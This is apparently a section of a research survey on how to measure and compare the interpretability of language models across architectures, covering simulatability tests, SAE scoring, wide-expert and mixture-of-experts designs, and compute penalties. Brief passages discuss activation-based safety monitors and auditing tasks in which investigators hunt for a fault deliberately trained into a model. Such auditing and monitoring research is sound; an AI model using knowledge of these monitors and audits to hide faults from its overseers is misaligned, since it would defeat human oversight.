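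*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses language models as predictors and reports that self-explanations improved their predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The relationship with model size was mixed, so these results don't show a consistent tradeoff with capability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a copy of the model's architecture to imitate the model's outputs, with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy as the score. Such a copy may learn from patterns that a person would never notice.

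Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a language model can do well on these tests while hardly using the explanations. Their simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies people's professions from biographies. The classifier was right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

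On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with only the task description and the class names. To reach 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, because perfect predictions on the half of the cases that the classifier got right contribute only 50 points. Language models and classifiers apparently make some of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions. For the class "dentist", one method gave the concept "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and another "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", yet both methods averaged 71.2% on the set of professions that included that class.

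Renaming the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on is meant to stop the simulator from answering from general knowledge, but Poché and colleagues showed that it rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean. They added a dummy explanation that only revealed which real class each label stood for, and it beat all the genuine methods. The explanations that score well under this scheme may therefore just be the ones that leak the labels.

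These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Stronger ones might use explanations better, but they might also solve the task better without explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, including more of the classifier's mistakes, choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and always testing a dummy explanation that leaks the labels.

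Another useful control is to supply an explanation from a model other than the one being predicted. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain could therefore come from information about the passage, and only 5.8 points look specific to Llama.

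### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose people can predict one model 70% of the time and another 75% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of independent judgements per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

If each participant makes 20 judgements, this seems to require only 63 people per model. But judgements by the same person aren't independent, since someone who has grasped the rule will get most of them right. In Baer and colleagues' group with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy had a standard deviation of 23.7 points between participants. With that much variation for both models, the number of people per model is

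7.84 × 2 × 0.237² / 0.05² ≈ 350.

That is about 7,000 judgements per model instead of 1,250. Detecting a 10-point gap would take a quarter as many people. Having the same people predict both models could also reduce the number, as long as learning about one model doesn't affect their predictions of the other.

More participants can't make up for a narrow set of test cases. If 350 people all answer the same 20 questions, the result may be precise for those questions but wrong for the model's behaviour in general. The evaluator also needs to sample enough inputs and account for variation between them in the analysis.

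### Cost, expertise and large language models

Simple online studies are affordable. Baer and colleagues paid £3 per person, so a four-model comparison with 350 people each would cost about £4,200 in payments. Testing every part of a model costs much more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that their method would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a tiny model by current standards.

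Hiring experts is likely to be the larger expense. Participants in Baer and colleagues' study typically finished in about 12 minutes, whereas Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit. Laypeople could predict a language model's answers from a written explanation, but few could use a diagram of its neurons. If researchers give experts a diagram of a sparse model and give laypeople a written summary of a dense one, the scores will depend on the participants and the format as much as on the models.

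It is also unclear whether results from small models carry over to large language models. In most of these studies, people predicted a price, a choice between two classes or a choice between two images. A language model can write a long answer in many acceptable ways, so researchers have to decide which differences count as a wrong prediction. Asking only yes-or-no questions avoids this problem but leaves out most of what the model does.

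A model's capability can distort the score in either direction. On questions that participants can answer themselves, a more accurate model is easier to predict because they can assume it will be right. They can't do this on questions beyond their ability, where a more capable model may become harder to predict even if its internal workings are no more complicated. Balancing the model's right and wrong answers in the test helps with the questions participants can answer, but wrong answers become rare as models improve, so the test increasingly depends on unusual cases.

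Finally, a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that its explanations can vary too. If a model gives its most common answer to each question 80% of the time, even a perfect forecaster would predict 80% of single runs correctly on average. An evaluator can estimate this limit by running the model repeatedly on each test question. Two models that people understand equally well could have different limits, so the evaluator needs to report each model's limit beside the forecasters' accuracy.

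## Comparing models with different architectures

Prediction tests work on any architecture because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. The other scores need parts to count or describe, and different architectures have different parts. In a dense transformer, every neuron runs on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides each layer's neurons among many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Some models, such as Steerling, have slots for concepts. SAE latents belong to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations, rather than to the model itself.

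A score designed for one of these units may be undefined for a model that lacks it. For example, researchers can score written descriptions of whole experts, but a dense model has no experts to describe. A broader definition of a unit can help. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input, which covers neurons, latents and directions in activation space, but excludes larger parts such as attention heads. This gives nearly every model something to score, but it doesn't make the scores comparable, because a neuron may be a natural unit in one model and an arbitrary one in another. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying neurons won't be informative if a network stores its information in directions that don't line up with them. A low neuron score can therefore mean either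 that the model is hard to understand or that neurons were the wrong unit to score.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing different architectures by scoring interpretability only within a family of models. It counts nonzero coefficients for linear models and nodes for decision trees. This is sensible, but it excludes the comparison people usually want from a tradeoff curve, between an ordinary model and one with a more interpretable design.

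### Giving each expert its own output

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, compared three architectures directly. The designs differ in how each layer's MLP produces its update, the list of 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. In a standard MoE layer, every expert that the router picks produces a full list, and the layer adds the lists together:

y = Σ α_e f_e(x), summed over the chosen experts.

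Here x is the residual stream, f_e(x) is expert e's list, and α_e is the router's weight for that expert. Each number in y (an output coordinate) therefore mixes contributions from all the chosen experts.

In a wide-expert layer, each expert still reads all of x but can write only to its own output coordinates. The language models have 768 experts for 768 coordinates, so each expert writes a single number:

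y_e = α_e u_e(x) if the router picks expert e, and 0 otherwise.

The expert computes u_e(x) with eight neurons of its own. The router picks 38 experts for each token, so at most 38 of the 768 output coordinates are nonzero.

Mankash and colleagues first tried the design on an artificial task with 32 hidden causes. All three architectures predicted equally well, but each output coordinate of the wide-expert model was associated with fewer causes. They then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens, half from scientific documents and half from code.

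### Correcting for descriptions that fit everything

To score a coordinate, the researchers ran 1,024 new passages through the model and kept the token in each passage where the coordinate was most active. A language model wrote a description from the 20 strongest examples, then rated from 0 to 10 how well the description fitted the next 20. The raw score, r, is the average rating divided by 10.

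A vague description can get a high raw score. "Computer code" fits about half of the training text, so it will often fit a coordinate's examples without identifying anything particular to that coordinate. The researchers therefore rated the same examples against the description of a different coordinate from the same layer. If that gives an average of q, then

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q).

A coordinate with a raw score of 0.60 and a shuffled score of 0.20 has a specificity of (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50. Specificity is 0 if a coordinate's own description does no better than one borrowed from another coordinate, and 1 if it fits perfectly.

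The table gives the average over 100 coordinates from each of the 19 layers. The loss figures are averages over two training runs, but the interpretability scores come from only one trained model of each design.

| Model | Loss | Raw score | Shuffled score | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Wide-expert | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| Standard MoE | 2.22 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |

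Standard MoE has the best raw score but the worst specificity. Code made up 56.2% of its coordinates' strongest examples, so descriptions of one coordinate often fitted another. On these figures, the wide-expert model has lower loss and higher specificity than the dense one. Standard MoE stays on the Pareto frontier because its loss is much lower.

The wide-expert model leads the dense model by only 0.028 on the raw score but by 0.148 on specificity, so most of its lead comes from the correction. The correction is appropriate when a borrowed description fits because it is vague, but a borrowed description can also fit because two coordinates respond to the same thing. If two coordinates both respond to Python import statements and both have accurate descriptions, each description fits the other coordinate's examples just as well. When paired, both coordinates would have a specificity of 0,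 although both are easy to understand. Specificity therefore depends on how much a model's coordinates differ from one another, as well as on how well people can describe them. It also uses only strongly active examples, so it measures a description's recall but not its precision.

### Rotating the coordinates

Mankash and colleagues also scored a random rotation of each model's updates. A rotation replaces the coordinates with new ones but loses no information. Suppose one coordinate, with value a, responds to cities, and another, with value b, responds to closing brackets. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

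(a + b) / √2 and (a − b) / √2.

These two numbers still determine a and b, but each number now responds to both cities and brackets. So if the model's own coordinates are unusually readable, rotation should lower the score.

Rotation lowered specificity only for the wide-expert model, from 0.523 to 0.384. The dense model scored 0.375 both before and after rotation, and the standard MoE went from 0.268 to 0.289, a difference within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the wide-expert model's lead comes from its particular coordinates, since after rotation it scores almost the same as the dense model.

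The same result shows that the dense model's output coordinates are no more readable than random directions, so its native score of 0.375 is weak evidence of how interpretable the model is. The dense model's neurons, which the comparison didn't include, might be a fairer choice. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which can lead the model to use neurons as separate units during training.

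### How an SAE changes the gap

Mankash and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer of the dense and wide-expert models, using the same updates they had already scored. Each SAE had 12,288 latents and kept 38 active at a time. They also trained SAEs on the residual stream after each complete layer, which includes the outputs of attention and earlier layers.

| What they scored | Dense | Wide-expert | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
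|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native output coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.148 | 0.095 to 0.204 |
| SAE latents, same updates | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.067 | 0.027 to 0.110 |
| SAE latents, after the complete layer | 0.506 | 0.523 | 0.017 | −0.018 to 0.052 |

An SAE on the same updates reduces the gap by more than half. After the complete layer, the gap is too small to distinguish from zero. Someone willing to train SAEs would therefore gain much less from the wide-expert design than the native scores suggest. The intervals account for variation between layers and coordinates, but not between training runs.

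The SAE scores cover only what the SAE captures. On the shared updates, the dense model's SAEs missed 6.2% of the variance and the wide-expert model's missed 0.3%. This difference is unsurprising, because the wide-expert update has at most 38 nonzero numbers and the SAE can use 38 latents, so it could in principle copy them. The averages also leave out latents that were never or almost never active, which were about 52% of the dense model's latents and 70% of the wide-expert model's.

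No SAEs were trained on the standard MoE model, which had the lowest loss by far. If an SAE raised its specificity above 0.556, standard MoE would beat the other two models on both loss and specificity, leaving no tradeoff among these three designs.

### Cleaner neurons inside ordinary experts

Standard MoE did worst in that comparison, but Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that standard MoE models have more interpretable neurons than dense ones. They tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of LaTeX and code. They used sparse probing, as SAEBench does, but on neurons instead of latents, with 1 to 64 neurons per classifier.

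If one neuron is enough to identify a concept, the model hasn't spread that concept over many neurons. MoE models often did nearly as well with one neuron as with 64, but dense models usually needed more than one. The MoE model OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts did better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

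These results needn't conflict with those of Mankash and colleagues, because the two studies scored different units. Herbst and colleagues scored the neurons inside each expert, while Mankash and colleagues scored the output coordinates that the experts write to. Suppose one expert has a neuron that responds only to closing brackets, another has a neuron that responds only to cities, and both write to output coordinate 5. Both neurons are easy to describe, but coordinate 5 responds to both brackets and cities. A standard MoE model's output coordinates can therefore be hard to interpret even when the neurons inside its experts are easy to interpret.

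The studies also measured different things about their units. Sparse probing finds the neuron that best matches a given concept, so a model could score well with 58 clean neurons and thousands of messy ones. Specificity measures how well people could describe a typical coordinate from a sample.

The size of the MoE advantage may also be overstated. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best layer of a dense model but the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. A dense model with 32 layers has 32 candidates, while an MoE model with 64 experts in each of 32 layers has 2,048, and the best of 2,048 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the best of 32. Each expert's classifier was also trained and tested only on the tokens routed to that expert. If a router spreads 5,000 tokens evenly and uses 6% of its experts at a time, each expert gets about 300 tokens, of which 75 are for testing.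 Models with more experts and sparser routing have more candidates and fewer tokens for each, so the search could account for part of the trend with sparsity. Repeating the search with shuffled concept labels would give an estimate of that part.

Other evidence on neurons points to a smaller difference between dense and MoE models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, found the two roughly similar. It estimated that about 90% of the neurons in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The audits were preliminary, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. If the estimate is about right, though, a native score based on neurons would put both kinds of model near the top of the scale.

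### Native units, the best tool or a shared task

An evaluator can deal with mismatched units in three ways. They can score each model's native units, score each model with the best tool available for it, or skip the units and measure success on a task that every model can be part of. The results for the dense and wide-expert models show how much the choice matters, if we let the SAE stand in for the best tool:

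| Policy | Question it answers | Dense | Wide-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native units | How much can people read in the model without training another one? | 0.375 | 0.523 |
| Best tool | How well can people understand the model with current methods? | 0.489 | 0.556 |
| Shared task | Does access to the model's internals help with a particular job? | 92.5% | 95.5% |

The percentages in the last row come from a test in which a simple classifier used the model's output coordinates to recognize requests about building explosives.

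Scoring each model's **native units** is the right policy for testing whether a new design makes a model's own parts easier to read. It gives the design credit for structure that nobody had to recover afterwards. But someone has to decide which native unit to score, and choosing neurons rather than output coordinates could reverse the ranking of a dense model and an MoE model.

Native scores also depend partly on the tools used to describe the units. Cammarata contrasts the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the methods changed between those figures, so Zvi Mowshowitz is right to object, in *I Can See Everything*, that the comparison isn't like-for-like.

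A developer deciding whether to give up capability for an interpretable design should care more about scores that use the best available tool for each model. The alternative is an ordinary model plus whatever tools exist, so the native gap of 0.148 overstates the benefit of the wide-expert model to anyone who can train an SAE.

Interpretability scores change as tools improve, even if the models stay the same. For example, the Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

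The preferred kind of tool can change too. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully decomposing models into interpretable components to nearer-term safety work. Full decomposition had proved difficult, while translating a model's activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

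*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a model's activity into text. One language model writes a description of the activity at one point in the residual stream, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The two are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The method doesn't require neurons, experts or latents, so an evaluator could use it to compare models built from different parts. However, on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, so an evaluator could raise a model's score just by training the two language models for longer.

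Both translators also start as copies of the model under study. A more capable model therefore gets more capable translators, and its interpretability score could rise for that reason alone. Using the same outside model to translate for every architecture would avoid this, but it might translate some models' activity better than others'.

Best-tool scores should come with a date and a list of the tools tried. When a better tool appears, the evaluator has to rescore every model. Each model should also get the same budget for adapting tools. Otherwise, a new architecture would look less interpretable simply because researchers have spent years developing methods for dense transformers.

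Scoring models on a shared task is the policy closest to the reason people want interpretable models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly recommends working directly on practical safety problems and using empirical feedback to measure progress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a task of this kind, in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The agents did better with the written translations than with the baseline methods.

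To compare architectures, an evaluator could train the same hidden fault into each model and give investigators equal time to find it, with and without access to the model's internals. The success rate with access shows how well people can oversee the model, and the difference between the two rates shows how much access to the internals helps. Investigators might find a fault from the outputs alone, which is useful but isn't evidence that they understand the mechanism.

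The rules of the task can still favour one architecture. Mankash and colleagues tried to make each model begin a refusal by adding a fixed set of values to seven of its native coordinates. The wide-expert model began a refusal on all 100 hazardous requests, and the dense model on 2, the same number as without the intervention. But if the dense model spreads refusal over hundreds of coordinates, seven may be too few, and a direction that used all those hundreds might have worked. The result shows that a few coordinates can control the wide-expert model's next token, but not that the dense model is hard to steer. In the detection task, where the classifier could use any of the coordinates, the gap was only three percentage points.

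### A protocol for matching the models

Whichever policy an evaluator chooses, differences in size, training and measurement can be mistaken for differences in interpretability. The following steps deal with the main ones.

1. **Loss.** Measure every model's loss on the same new text. If the models divide text into tokens differently, use loss per byte, because loss per token isn't comparable. Train each architecture at several sizes so that some of the models have about the same loss. The dense and wide-expert models differ by only 0.035, but standard MoE is 0.197 below the wide-expert model, so its lower specificity might partly reflect a more capable model.

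2. **Compute.** Report operations per token, total training compute and the number of parameters, since it is rarely possible to match all three. The dense and wide-expert models use almost the same number of operations per token, but the wide-expert model has 2.6 times as many parameters. In a smaller pilot, Mankash and colleagues also trained a dense model with as many parameters as the wide-expert one. It used twice as many operations per token and saw half as many tokens, so total training compute was about equal. The dense model's best training loss was 2.828, compared with 2.961 for the wide-expert model. With that way of matching, the wide-expert design does cost some capability.

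3. **Data.** Use the same text in the same order, and compare the models at several points in training. In the 19-layer runs plotted in the paper, the dense model had the lower loss for about the first 5.5 billion tokens and the wide-expert model had the lower loss after that. Stopping at 5 billion would have reversed their order on the capability axis.

4. **Layers.** Score every layer if possible. Otherwise, match layers by the fraction of the way through the model. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) looked for layers where replacing some of a model's activity changed its answer in an interpretable way. The effect appeared 60% of the way through Gemma 4 31B and 56% to 66% of the way through Qwen3.6-27B, so fractions lined up fairly well there. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave no interpretable result at any depth because it wasn't accurate enough at the task. Fractions are therefore a reasonable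 starting point, but a single layer is risky. Specificity had a standard deviation across layers of 0.030 in the wide-expert model and 0.138 in standard MoE.

5. **Unit counts.** Score the same number of units per layer, and publish how many units each model has in total and how many are active on a typical token. Over 19 layers, the dense and wide-expert models both have 14,592 output coordinates, but at most 722 are active on one token in the wide-expert model, while nearly all of them are in the dense one. That is a real advantage for someone tracing a single prediction, and average specificity doesn't include it. If we count neurons instead, the dense model has 8,645 and the wide-expert model has 116,736, of which 5,776 run on each token. Someone who wanted to understand every neuron would have far more to read in the wide-expert model.

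6. **Random rotations.** Score several random rotations of the same activity in each model, using the same text, judge and sample size. Publish the native and rotated scores separately, since subtracting one from the other would hide a model that is readable in any direction. If a model's native units score no higher than its rotated ones, as happened with the dense model, try another native unit before concluding that the model is hard to understand.

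## Turning the scores into a curve and a compute penalty

Matching two models on size, data and units makes them comparable, but a curve needs more than one model of each design. A single model may have turned out well or badly by luck, and a line between two models mixes the effect of design with the effects of size and settings.

### Collecting the points

To produce a defensible curve, an evaluator should train each design at several sizes and, at each size, try several values of whatever setting trades capability for interpretability. Gao and colleagues could distinguish the effects of sparsity and width only because they varied the two separately. The ordinary design needs as much tuning as the interpretable one, since tuning it badly makes the penalty for interpretability look smaller than it is.

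The evaluator should then repeat the training with different random seeds, at least for the smaller models, and plot the uncertainty on both axes. Suppose model B has a clearly lower loss than model C, and B scores 30 on interpretability while C scores 20. If each score has a standard error of 10, the difference between them has a standard error of about 14, so there is only about a 76% chance that B is more interpretable.

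A bootstrap can turn these errors into a band around the frontier. The evaluator resamples whole training runs, keeping each run's loss and score together. They then resample the tasks or features within each run and redraw the frontier. After a few thousand repeats, they can also report how often each model stays on the frontier.

Choosing the best of many noisy points makes the frontier look better than it is. If ten models are equally interpretable and each score has a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.03 too high on average. Retraining the frontier models with new seeds and plotting only the new results removes this bias.

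An evaluator can compare designs at matched capability by taking models with the same loss and comparing their scores, as Gao and colleagues did to get their 16-fold difference in circuit size. The difference in scores is only as meaningful as the score's units. The evaluator can also compare designs at matched interpretability, by taking models with the same score and comparing the compute each needs to reach a given loss. An ordinal score is enough for this, but the comparison can't be made if the designs' scores don't overlap, for example because no ordinary model scores as high as the interpretable ones.

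### From a loss gap to a compute factor

A loss gap of 0.1 means little to someone planning a training run, so it helps to convert the gap into an effective-compute penalty. The most direct way is to train the ordinary design with several amounts of compute. Suppose this design reaches losses of 2.60, 2.39 and 2.20 with 1, 4 and 16 units of compute, and an interpretable model needs 16 units to reach 2.39. The ordinary design needs 4, so the penalty is fourfold.

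With only one budget per design, the evaluator has to assume how fast loss falls. Mankash and colleagues trained their dense, wide-expert and standard MoE models for the same number of tokens, with nearly equal compute per token. As an illustration, assume that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.060. Then

compute factor = (higher loss / lower loss)^(1/0.060).

The wide-expert model had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.452 for the dense model, which is equivalent to a 1.27-fold gain in compute. The standard MoE model had a loss of 2.22, so the wide-expert model has a 4.1-fold compute penalty relative to it. The standard MoE model also used 3.3% more compute per token, and adjusting for that lowers the penalty to about 4.0-fold.

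In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted the exponent to ordinary language models trained on web text, whereas Mankash and colleagues used scientific documents and code. With an exponent of −0.070, the 4.1-fold penalty would be 3.4-fold. The calculation also assumes that all three designs improve at the same rate.

A small error in loss can cause a large error in the estimated compute gain. If the loss gap between the dense and wide-expert models were 0.01 smaller or larger, the gain would be 1.19-fold or 1.36-fold, respectively. Two training runs per design aren't enough to estimate the gain that precisely.

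The formula also lets loss fall towards zero, but some of the next token is unpredictable however good the model is. A more realistic formula adds an irreducible loss:

loss = L∞ + A × compute^(−b).

Madsen and colleagues estimate L∞ at 1.857 for their ordinary next-token models. If we use that value and choose b so that both curves have the same slope at the dense model's loss, the gain stays at about 1.28-fold, but the penalty rises from 4.1-fold to 5.8-fold. The change is larger for standard MoE because its loss is closer to the assumed floor, where each improvement takes more compute.

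### Which baseline is a fair match

The same wide-expert model can therefore have a compute gain or a penalty, depending on the baseline. Which baseline is fair depends partly on the interpretability score, as the three models show:

| Interpretability score | Dense | Wide-expert | Standard MoE | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw description score | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.630 | Standard MoE |
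| Specificity, native coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 | Wide-expert and standard MoE |
| Specificity, SAE latents | 0.489 | 0.556 | Not measured | Unknown |

On the raw score, standard MoE is better on both axes, so a developer who chose the wide-expert model would take a 4.1-fold compute penalty and get a less interpretable model. On native specificity, the wide-expert model has the same penalty but raises the score from 0.268 to 0.523. The dense model isn't on the frontier in either case, so the 1.27-fold gain over it matters little to someone who could train a standard MoE model instead.

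If the evaluator allows SAEs, the dense model's latents score 0.489, close to the 0.523 for the wide-expert model's native coordinates, and Mankash and colleagues call the two comparable. It is then fair to compare the two models at roughly equal interpretability, and the wide-expert model has the 1.27-fold advantage. The compute for training the SAEs should count towards the dense model's total. Nobody can judge the 4.1-fold penalty against standard MoE in the same way until someone trains SAEs on that model too.

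### The Steerling scaling study

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs tested whether the penalty for an interpretable design grows with scale. They used two ordinary designs, an autoregressive model, which predicts the next token, and a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64. They then trained a version of each with a concept module between the last layer and the output.

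The concept module splits the model's final list of numbers, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 labelled concepts, such as "academic publishers", u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible token splits exactly into contributions from the individual concepts and from ε.

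To measure the compute penalty, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, giving the smaller models more text so that each run at a given budget used about the same compute. At each budget, they fitted a parabola of loss against the logarithm of model size and took its minimum as the best achievable loss. They then fitted a power law to the four minima to get the exponent. The models in each pair had the same backbone, text and optimizer, which makes this a much fairer test than a comparison with unrelated models.

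| Design | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

Taken literally, the fits by Madsen and colleagues imply that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the concept module's compute penalty by about 28% for autoregressive models and 46% for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. But the offset they describe is a shift in the exponents, and two power laws with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart. The intervals for the loss exponents don't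 overlap in either pair.

The researchers don't take the steeper slopes literally either. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% at 8 billion parameters. They think the smallest concept models waste much of their capacity, which raises their losses and makes the later improvement look faster than it is. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the claim of a fixed offset, because if the smallest models' results are unreliable, the true penalty could be shrinking, constant or slowly growing.

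The irreducible losses support the same conclusion. Irreducible loss is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text is, and both models in a pair saw the same text. The drop from 1.857 to 1.193 therefore more likely means that the fits can't identify the irreducible loss than that concepts make text more predictable.

The compute range is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude stated in the paper. The listed budgets span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the concept models. The two kinds of model have the same compute target only at 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 operations. Publishing the loss gap at those budgets, and at a few larger ones with a concept library that grows with the model, would test the claim more directly than comparing exponents.

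### The 8-billion-parameter test

Guide Labs then trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with a concept module, with about 250 times the largest compute budget in the sweep. The fit with an irreducible loss predicted a loss of 2.61, and the model reached 2.72. A plain power law predicted about 2.25, an error more than four times as large. This is good evidence for including an irreducible loss when extrapolating.

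A miss of 0.11 is still a substantial difference in compute, a factor of about 1.8 on a curve with the diffusion concept models' exponent of −0.072 and no floor. The factor would be larger on a curve that flattens out. Steerling-8B's training text and masking schedule also differed from those in the sweep, which may explain part of the miss.

The test shows that the loss of a large concept model is roughly predictable. To measure the concept module's penalty at that size, someone would have to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same data. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. That is a respectable result for its training compute, but the models differ in data, design and training,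 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module.

### Metrics that ordinary models lack

The study uses four interpretability metrics, all of which generally improved with compute in the sweep. The table shows the values that the compute-only fits predicted for Steerling-8B.

| Metric | What it measures | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting labelled concepts in a passage | 0.002 | 0.002 |
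| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the output that comes from concepts and not the remainder | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | A language model's rating of how well the tokens a concept promotes match its label | 3.870 | 3.770 |

An ordinary model has no concept module, so it has no score on any of these measures. The study can compare the loss of ordinary and concept models, and small concept models with large ones, but it can't place an ordinary model on the same tradeoff curve. Giving ordinary models a zero would assume that they are less interpretable without testing it. A shared measure, such as how well people can predict each model's behavior, would make the comparison possible.

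The metrics also need null models for comparison. Concept loss is averaged over all 33,732 labelled concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. If a typical passage contains eight, a null model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. By this rough calculation, Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 is hard to distinguish from the null model's.

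Concept contribution is easy to misread because it includes the unlabelled concepts. For a given output token, it is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|),

where each term is that part's contribution to the token's score. Contributions of 1, 6 and 1 would give 7/8, or 0.875, although only an eighth comes from concepts with a human-readable label. Reporting the known share separately would fix this.

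Some settings change the metrics with little or no effect on capability. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters, one schedule for feeding the correct concept labels into the model during training gave an alignment of about 3.7, and another gave 2.6, with no visible difference in capability. Storing the unlabelled concepts in a compressed form lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, again with no visible difference in capability. A curve with only one setting per model size would not show this variation.

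The scores also depend on how the developer splits compute between model size and training text. At a fixed budget, larger models did better on concept loss and independence, while models trained on more text did better on alignment. When Madsen and colleagues fitted the metrics to model size and text separately, the predicted independence loss for Steerling-8B changed from 2.157 to 0.624. The measured loss, 1.550, is better than the first prediction but worse than the second. Instruction tuning then raised the loss to 2.863, so an evaluator should compare models at the same stage of training.

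### What people made of the concept library

Language models built the concept library by tagging text and naming clusters of similar tags, so Madsen and colleagues checked whether people recognized the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words most characteristic of passages with that concept. They named the concept and rated how coherent the words were. Annotators judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, and that the words were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

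Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or lower, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name.

This is fairly good evidence that the naming process works, although it covers a tiny part of the library. It isn't evidence that people understand Steerling, because the annotators judged words from the training text and never saw the model's activity or predicted its output. The model could use a well-named concept in a way that its name doesn't suggest.

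### What sparser designs cost

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, measured a compute penalty more directly. In their ParityTransformer, a bottleneck before each block of neurons rewrites the residual stream as a few active features from a large fixed dictionary. The neurons receive only these features. A formula calculates each feature's direction from its index number, which saves the memory and time needed to store and load a learned dictionary.

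The researchers trained ordinary transformers to within 1% of the ParityTransformers' loss, then compared the number of tokens and the time per token:

| Model | Extra tokens | Extra time per token | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7× | 1.22× | About 8× |
| 205 million parameters | 9.4× | 1.47× | About 14× |

Mack and colleagues report a compute penalty of 8 to 14 times at 1.3 billion parameters, but in their measurements the higher figure comes from the smaller model. A version of the smaller model with a deeper feature hierarchy took 2.06 times as long per token, for a total penalty of about 19 times. These are ratios of training time on particular hardware, so better software could change them.

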